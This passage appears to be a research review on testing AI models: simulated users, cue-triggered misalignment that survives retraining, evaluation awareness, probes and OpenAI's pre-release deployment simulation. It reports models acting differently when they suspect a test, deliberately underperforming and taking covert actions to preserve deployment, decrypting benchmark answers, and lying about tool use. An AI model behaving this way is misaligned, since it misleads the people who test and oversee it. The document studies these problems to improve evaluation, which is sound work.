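Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator alone could change the result. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They then selected 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. If $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations, the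 simulator's error is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|.$$

For American participants, the error was 15.1 points, and it went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Part of the first difference probably comes from the small number of runs, because an agent that can solve a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

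The simulator also represented some people better than others. Its error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second, a difference that a single simulated customer would have hidden. Success rates in the other three countries did not differ significantly.

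Training on real conversations can improve a simulator. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o playing the user without such training predicted users' accuracy on individual questions worse than the tested model's own free answers did. After training on conversations covering 60% of the questions, its correlation with users' accuracy on the rest rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. But Llama's free answers already had a correlation of 0.61, so for that model the trained simulator was only slightly better than a much simpler test.

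A simulator that raised every model's score equally would still be useful for comparing models. These studies provide little evidence on whether simulators rank models correctly, because each tested people with only one to three models. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They also warn that their findings may not extend to settings such as coding or medicine, so a simulator that passes this check for airline bookings would need a separate check before being used to test medical advice.

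## Prompt cues that change how a model behaves

Replacing a simulated customer with a person changes many features of a conversation at once, but much smaller changes can also affect how a model behaves. With some models, an instruction to write the answer as a Python string turns a harmless answer into a dangerous one, even though the question itself is unchanged.

A cue in the prompt may resemble something in the model's training data and bring out behaviour the model learned there. Other cues make the prompt look like a test. An isolated question rarely resembles problematic training data, so a test that uses one can miss behaviour that some users would meet. It can also produce behaviour that users would never see, because an isolated question often looks like a test.

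### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice, to questions unrelated to code. They called this broader misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

Mixing the harmful training examples with harmless ones, or training on harmless examples afterwards, seems to remove the harmful behaviour when the test consists of ordinary questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these methods remove the behaviour or only hide it. The title refers to harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt shares features with the harmful training data.

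In one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote poisonous recipes for fish dishes and normal recipes for other dishes, and the experimenters trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then wrote a second version of eight open-ended questions from the earlier work, adding a mention of fish or the sea to each. For example, "How do I make a quick buck?" became a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The two versions have much the same meaning, so a difference in the answers suggests that the cue caused it.

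No training mixture led to misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the questions. But after training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to the maritime business question and 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, though neither question is about cooking. The experimenters sampled only 100 answers to each question, so the counts are small, but the rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes and the effect appeared in both models. The same version of GPT-4o matched the original on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

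In a second experiment, the researchers trained at least three models on each mixture of insecure code and harmless chat replies. They then asked each model the original eight questions, with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

| Training data | Python-string prompt | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
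| 20% insecure code | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Any mixture up to 90% | No | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |

Without the extra training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt, so the format instruction alone did not cause the misalignment. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data made GPT-4o only slightly safer when the cue was present. Without the cue, even the model trained on the 90% mixture gave almost no misaligned answers. Diluting the insecure code therefore did much more to hide the misalignment than to remove it. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment with the cue when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

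If a share $q$ of the prompts in use contains the cue, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

$$r=q\,r_{\text{cue}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{plain}}.$$

Suppose one message in 200 contains the cue, and the model gives misaligned answers to 22.3% of those messages and to none of the others. The overall rate is then 0.11%, or about 1,100 answers per million. A test without the cue would find none of them, however many questions it included. This is an example of Kaur's warning about prompts that are rare in the test. It probably overstates the harm, because the 22.3% comes from open-ended questions, which leave more room for a bad answer than most requests for Python do.

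The average over eight questions also hides differences between them. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, training on some mixtures with more insecure code led GPT-4o to give fewer misaligned answers under the cue. To check this, the experimenters trained six models on each of three mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough in misalignment did not overlap. A tester who relied on one such question could rank two training mixtures in the wrong order.

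### What retraining leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat replies. After all 10,000, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python-string prompt, about ten times as often as without it. Three models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, compared with about one without the prompt. Retraining had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, and the evidence that it hid any is much weaker than for the mixtures.

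Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training to make the bad behaviour look expected. The experimenters applied it to data that taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a prompt specified a particular answer format. The system prompt instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After training, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the system prompt, but did so nearly every time with it.

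The persona also returned, less reliably, under a system prompt that told the model never to adopt any unexpected characters. A tester who correctly guessed the cue's meaning could still have missed that its opposite also worked. But results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the persona returned only for prompts very close to the original wording. Cues can be hard to predict, but these two cases don't show how many such cues a typical model has.

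Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up a toy one because they used small-scale supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. Training a model on its own outputs and including written reasoning in the training data, both features of real training, each weakened the effect. In another inoculation experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training prompt 11.6% of the time when trained on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues also note that the remedies often reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present, so developers have good reason to keep using them.

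Work at Anthropic provides better evidence that this happens in realistic training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become misaligned more generally. They then applied RLHF with chat-style prompts. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the misalignment disappeared from chat-style tests but persisted in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. On some of these tests, up to 70% of the original effect remained, though this does not mean the models misbehaved 70% of the time.

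MacDiarmid and colleagues called the result context-dependent misalignment. It is easier to find than a reaction to an odd phrase because the cue is a whole type of task, which a tester only has to include. But the safety training worked on single chat questions, so a test that uses only those gives the most favorable result.

### Context confusion

Advice that is right in one setting can be wrong in another, so removing every harmful example from the training data would not solve the problem. For example, it is good practice to keep research data so that others can check the results, but keeping an app's sensitive user data may violate the users' privacy. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat-tuned models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of behaviour that suited its setting, then asked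 them 1,000 questions from a related setting where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before training | Misaligned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Preserving and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
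| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

General tests barely detected the change. On the eight questions from the emergent misalignment work, none of the newly trained models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Adding general safety examples to the privacy training didn't reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one, but adding good answers from the affected setting did.

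The size of the effect depends on how closely the test matched the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each training example together with a test question in similar words, and a second model then made the questions more challenging. When Bakman and colleagues reworded the privacy questions, the misalignment rates fell but stayed well above their starting levels. The figures therefore show that harmless data can cause serious failures in a neighbouring subject, but they give little indication of how often ordinary training sets do so. With context confusion, unlike with insecure code, testers can't look for cues by searching the training data for bad examples, because it contains none.

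### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. It could bias test results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Recognising a test is different from acting on that recognition, and a little algebra shows why both matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $b_T$ when it takes a prompt for a test and at rate $b_R$ when it takes a prompt for real use. It takes a share $t_Q$ of test prompts for tests, and also a share $t_P$ of real prompts. If nothing else differs, then

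$$\text{test rate}-\text{use rate}=(t_Q-t_P)(b_T-b_R).$$

The first bracket measures detection and the second measures the change in behaviour. For example, a model might recognise 99% of tests and mistake 5% of real prompts for tests. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 3% of the time otherwise, its misbehaviour rate would be about 1.0% in tests and 2.9% in real use. If the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, the gap would be zero however good it was at spotting tests.

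The most detailed measurements of detection come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from June 2026, compared GPT-5.2's behaviour on real ChatGPT traffic, on traditional tests and in simulated deployment, where a model writes the next reply in real past conversations. They used three measures:

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the complete transcript and classifies it as real traffic or an evaluation.
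- **Stated awareness.** A monitor reads the model's chain of thought and checks whether it explicitly reasons that it is in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.
- **Metagaming.** A monitor checks whether the chain of thought considers how someone might grade or oversee the model.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
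|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

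GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every traditional test, including private ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, which often look like exams.

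These figures describe what GPT-5.2 can detect when it is given a finished transcript and asked directly about it. It may detect less while working. On the maths problems, GPT-5.2 classified 99.93% of transcripts as tests when asked, but only 1.46% of its reasoning on those problems mentioned grading or oversight. This may be because the right answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on who wrote the problem.

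The pooled rate of 26.80% is a poor summary of how often GPT-5.2 realises it is being tested for scheming, because the 15 datasets behind it vary greatly in size. One dataset, which tests whether the model sabotages safety evaluations, supplied about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 transcripts and had a stated-awareness rate of 43.68%. Eight others had a rate of zero. Weighting each dataset equally gives an average of about 4.5%, which is still far above the rate in real traffic.

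A model may not write down everything that affects its answer, so the rate at which it mentions being tested is a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a high rate as a sign of unrealistic tests but does not treat a low rate as evidence that the model is unaware. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of recent findings, reports that researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

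### Metagaming

The third measure covers more than evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. A model that wonders whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is in training, a test or real use. A model might also know that it is being tested but be wrong about what the test rewards.

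OpenAI's reasoning model o3 stated awareness of being tested more often after reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before it had received any safety training. Over the part of training studied, the rate in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. The rate stayed at zero in capability tests, but metagaming rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise in metagaming, which also occurred in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

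One of their comparisons helps separate recognition from motive. In both versions of a question-answering task, they told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. During training, reasoning about evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to fail on purpose. Since the evaluation was equally easy to recognize in both versions, a measured rate of "awareness" partly reflects what the model stands to gain by thinking about the test.

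More metagaming did not reliably mean better or worse behaviour. In a scenario about a survey of the model's desire for power, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly overall. In another, where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether later training taught the model to act well for good reasons or to stop writing such thoughts down.

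### What probes detect

Researchers use probes to try to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, here "test" or "real use", from a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covered 37 open models and found more of this signal in the internal activity of almost all of them than in their answers.

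The difficulty is that test questions usually look like test questions. If every "test" example is multiple choice and every "real use" example is a casual request, a probe can succeed by detecting multiple choice. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the origin of a prompt with its format to separate the two:

- **Test origin, exam format:** questions from MMLU and two similar benchmarks.
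- **Test origin, free-form:** the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing conversational reasoning.
- **Real origin, free-form:** first messages that users had sent to a chatbot.
- **Real origin, exam format:** some of those user messages, which a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The probes read the activity of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained in the usual way, on exam-format tests and free-form user messages of matching length, and the other on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

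| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test origin, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test origin, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real origin, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real origin, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the exam format. It flagged almost every user request in that format as a test and missed every free-form test item. It still flagged almost no user messages when they were rewritten in formal academic language with their structure unchanged, so tone didn't matter. A probe's high accuracy on ordinary benchmark and chat prompts is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents that it is being tested.

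Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that probes can learn to distinguish tests from real use once format no longer reveals the answer. That conclusion seems too strong. The probe classified every first line of an everyday dialogue as a test, even though a model can't tell from such a line that it came from one. It may have learned only what MuTual dialogues look like. It also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as real use, although both are well-known safety tests. A probe that had learned the general idea of a test should have classified at least some of those prompts as tests.

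The experiment used one model and only simple linear probes. Devbunova questions the evidence from probes but does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends stricter checks: confirming that paired prompts mean the same thing, running a harmless control task, and testing whether the finding carries over to other formats.

A model that reacts only to exam format can still produce misleading test results, because its behaviour changes whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Rewriting questions as ordinary messages would help with a reaction to format, but if a model infers a test from a scenario's content, testers would need more realistic scenarios.

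### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they detect a test is more mixed than evidence on whether they can detect one. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found small effects. Sheshadri and colleagues compared models' compliance when they thought they were being observed with their compliance when they didn't, and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that models' stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour.

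Williams and colleagues had monitors rate, from 0 to 4, how strongly stated awareness influenced the model's decisions. The average was 1.14 for the scheming tests and 0.00062 for real traffic. These ratings can't establish the size of the effect, because a monitor sees only what the model wrote, not what it would have done without the thought.

Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence about what causes its behaviour. The FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested and showed more misaligned behaviour, which suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on suspecting that they were tests.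 But suppressing a feature for suspicious content might also make a model worse at noticing requests that really are suspicious, so lost awareness may not explain all of the extra misbehaviour.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations, the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better in tests than in use. The gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often misidentified the evaluation's purpose.

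The researchers then told the agent that it was in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. For example, an agent that believes a test rewards finishing the job has a reason to ignore a warning. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behaviour, but they may not explain the original gap, because the "comparable" real situations may also have been easier.

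A quick experiment on newer models seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" at the top cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

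The two results may be compatible, since that line both announces a test and hints at its purpose, which is the kind of information that mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. The two Fable models also show that a cue with almost no effect on one version can determine how the next one behaves. But peralice describes the work as very tentative. The main comparison covers one task, and the line was the most revealing of several that an earlier post had tried. Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, so its good record in honeypots may not extend to tasks that look less like traps.

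Some models misbehave in tests they have openly recognised as tests. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named the organisations that test for scheming and called its scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", yet took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. A tester who assumed that awareness always improves behaviour would adjust this model's score in the wrong direction.

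Recognizing a test can also distort measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence of skill at searching. Asking a single question without tools prevents this, which is one of the few ways a bare test is more secure than a realistic one.

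Developers now often report how common evaluation awareness is without saying how it affects the score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The audit's result is therefore less certain, and readers have no way to correct it. A tester could estimate the effect by running matched prompts with and without signs of a test and reporting the size and direction of the difference, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends. In that paper, the effect also depended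 on the type of cue and on the grader, so one pair of prompts would not be enough.

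## Testing a model on real conversations before release

Testers can't think of every cue that will matter in use, and prompts written for a test tend to look like test prompts. OpenAI's deployment simulation reduces both problems by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. When Williams and colleagues evaluated the method, GPT-5.2 identified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

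### The five steps

Suppose that GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how its successor, GPT-5.4, will behave.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and discards what followed.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product.
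3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't track yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader prompt for each kind and counts how many replies show it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the rates with the forecast.

Deployment simulation is a single-turn test because it scores one reply, but it is not context-free. The reply may come after twenty earlier messages containing the user's circumstances, corrections and half-finished work. The method brings the test prompts $Q$ close to the prompts in use $P$, and tries to bring the wrapping and generation settings close to those in use.

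Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how large an improvement they could have detected. The result is consistent with models doing much worse when a request arrives in pieces, because a prefix from late in a conversation already contains those pieces. The test still differs from real use because the older model wrote all the earlier replies. The new model never has to build on its own mistakes, and the user never reacts to what it writes. If a new model became more flattering over many turns, testing one reply per prefix could understate the problem.

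### The data and the rival forecasts

The evaluation used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March. Williams and colleagues made forecasts only for the last three models because they used the GPT-5 conversations as the starting point for the GPT-5.1 forecast.

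Eleven of the 20 tracked categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow or treats as harmful, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception or shirking, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the final reply in each conversation.

Two simpler forecasts served as baselines. The first came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluation, which uses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

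### Forecasting the direction of change

Across all three releases, there were 13 cases in which a disallowed-content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, including those without a challenging-prompts test, simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

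Much of the gap between 12 and 7 comes from one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts in that category, so all three comparisons between models were ties, which counted as three of the six misses. Simulation got all three extremism cases right, but it forecast the same rate, 1.3 per 100,000 replies, for all three new models. Those forecasts counted as a rise, a fall and a rise only because the simulated rates for the earlier models were 0.7, 1.9 and 0.8. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

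The predicted direction of change comes from comparing two simulated rates, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. For GPT-5.1, the simulated rate of harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The predicted direction was correct, even though the forecast rate was little more than half the real one.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Over 60 combinations of category and model, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

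That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that preserves this order will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast instead.

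Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a stricter test, which measures how well a forecast fits the number of cases later found. If $K$ of $N$ real replies show the misbehaviour, a forecast rate $p$ receives the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where lower is better. Simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test therefore gave no support to the claim that simulation beats assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66).

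The table shows five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate (no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

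Simulation was most accurate on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast that the rate would triple. It was least accurate on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and its real rate was 21 times the forecast.

Simulation's average was poor because of calculator hacking and fabricated facts, and without them it would have beaten the no-change forecast. But most methods look better without their worst errors, and a developer deciding whether to release a model can't know which forecasts to ignore.

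OpenAI gives more weight to the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but this split favours simulation because the no-change forecast is necessarily off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category in the first group. The split also can't be made before release, when nobody knows which categories will change that much.

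### How the registered forecasts changed

A single p-value also overstates the evidence that simulation beats the challenging prompts. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. These forecasts were not significantly better than those from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13) or the no-change forecast (p = 0.64).

After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. These forecasts beat the ones based on challenging prompts (p = 0.006). The team then found a mistake that had made the challenging-prompts forecasts worse. After they corrected it, simulation was still ahead in 6 of 9 categories, with p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the correction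 after seeing the outcomes.

They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, including a second correction that made their own method look worse. Still, only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The improved version may well be better, but proving that would require successful forecasts made before another release.

### Separating two sources of error

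A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulated environment differs from the product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations after release. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ the real rate for model $X$. Then

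$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

The prefix term compares the same model on two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment. The environment term compares simulated replies with real ones on the same model's traffic. If old prefixes double a rate and a flaw in the environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast will be exactly right.

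The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst estimate for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because improving a simulated environment is easier than predicting what users will do next.

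Sampling conversations from the latest weeks, rather than from the whole period as the evaluation did, might reduce the prefix error. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. But OpenAI also updated the system prompt and other settings during those periods, so changes in users' behaviour may not explain all the variation.

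The 2.5-fold figure comes from two similar models in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method works after a large jump in model capability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a jump. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and concluded that the most useful evaluations match the kind and length of work a model does in deployment. Replayed conversations with models that could not work for as long would contain few situations like those in which this model failed.

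### How rare a failure the method can find

Even a perfect simulation can miss rare misbehaviour. If each reply has probability $p$ of showing it, the chance that $n$ independent replies contain no case is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

If a behavior occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 replies should contain three cases on average, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A tester therefore needs about $3/p$ replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs at rate $p$.

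A single case gives only a rough estimate of the rate. One case in 100,000 replies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. It takes about 100 cases to reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate.

| True rate | Replies for a 95% chance of one case | Replies for about 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 million |
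| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A service that sent a billion replies would still produce about 100 such failures. Even one catastrophic failure, such as serious help with a weapon, might be too many, so OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for these risks.

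The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit catches any new kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the same arithmetic gives 95% confidence that no new kind occurred more often than about 2.9 times in 100,000 replies.

The assumption about the audit is difficult to check. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. This success is useful because the new model could show the behaviour even if the older conversations did not contain it. But the team already knew about calculator hacking, which was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, and the audit might be worse at catching subtler behaviours.

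Testers can find rarer failures by choosing conversations where those failures are more likely, then weighting the failure rate in each group of conversations by that group's share of real traffic. Suppose a classifier can pick out the 1% of conversations that contain every instance of a one-in-ten-million failure. Within that 1%, the rate is one in 100,000, so the new model needs to write only 300,000 replies instead of 30 million. The tester still needs a pool of 30 million conversations to select from. If the classifier misses the conversations where the failure happens, the estimate will be too low. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select useful conversations for safety tests.

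Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model fails, when failures are rare, by blending its raw token scores in different proportions with those of a less safe version that fails more often. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this took a thirtieth as many samples as ordinary sampling. A result from one small model is weak evidence that the saving would carry over to the one-in-ten-million case, but if it did, a million replies would give as good an estimate as 30 million.

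### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent might read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of systems that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would solve this problem but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

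- the original run, so that an identical request gets an identical result and a temporary fault can recur
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool requests and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, the study gave GPT-5.4 the earlier part of a task followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of information also raised the rate on its own.

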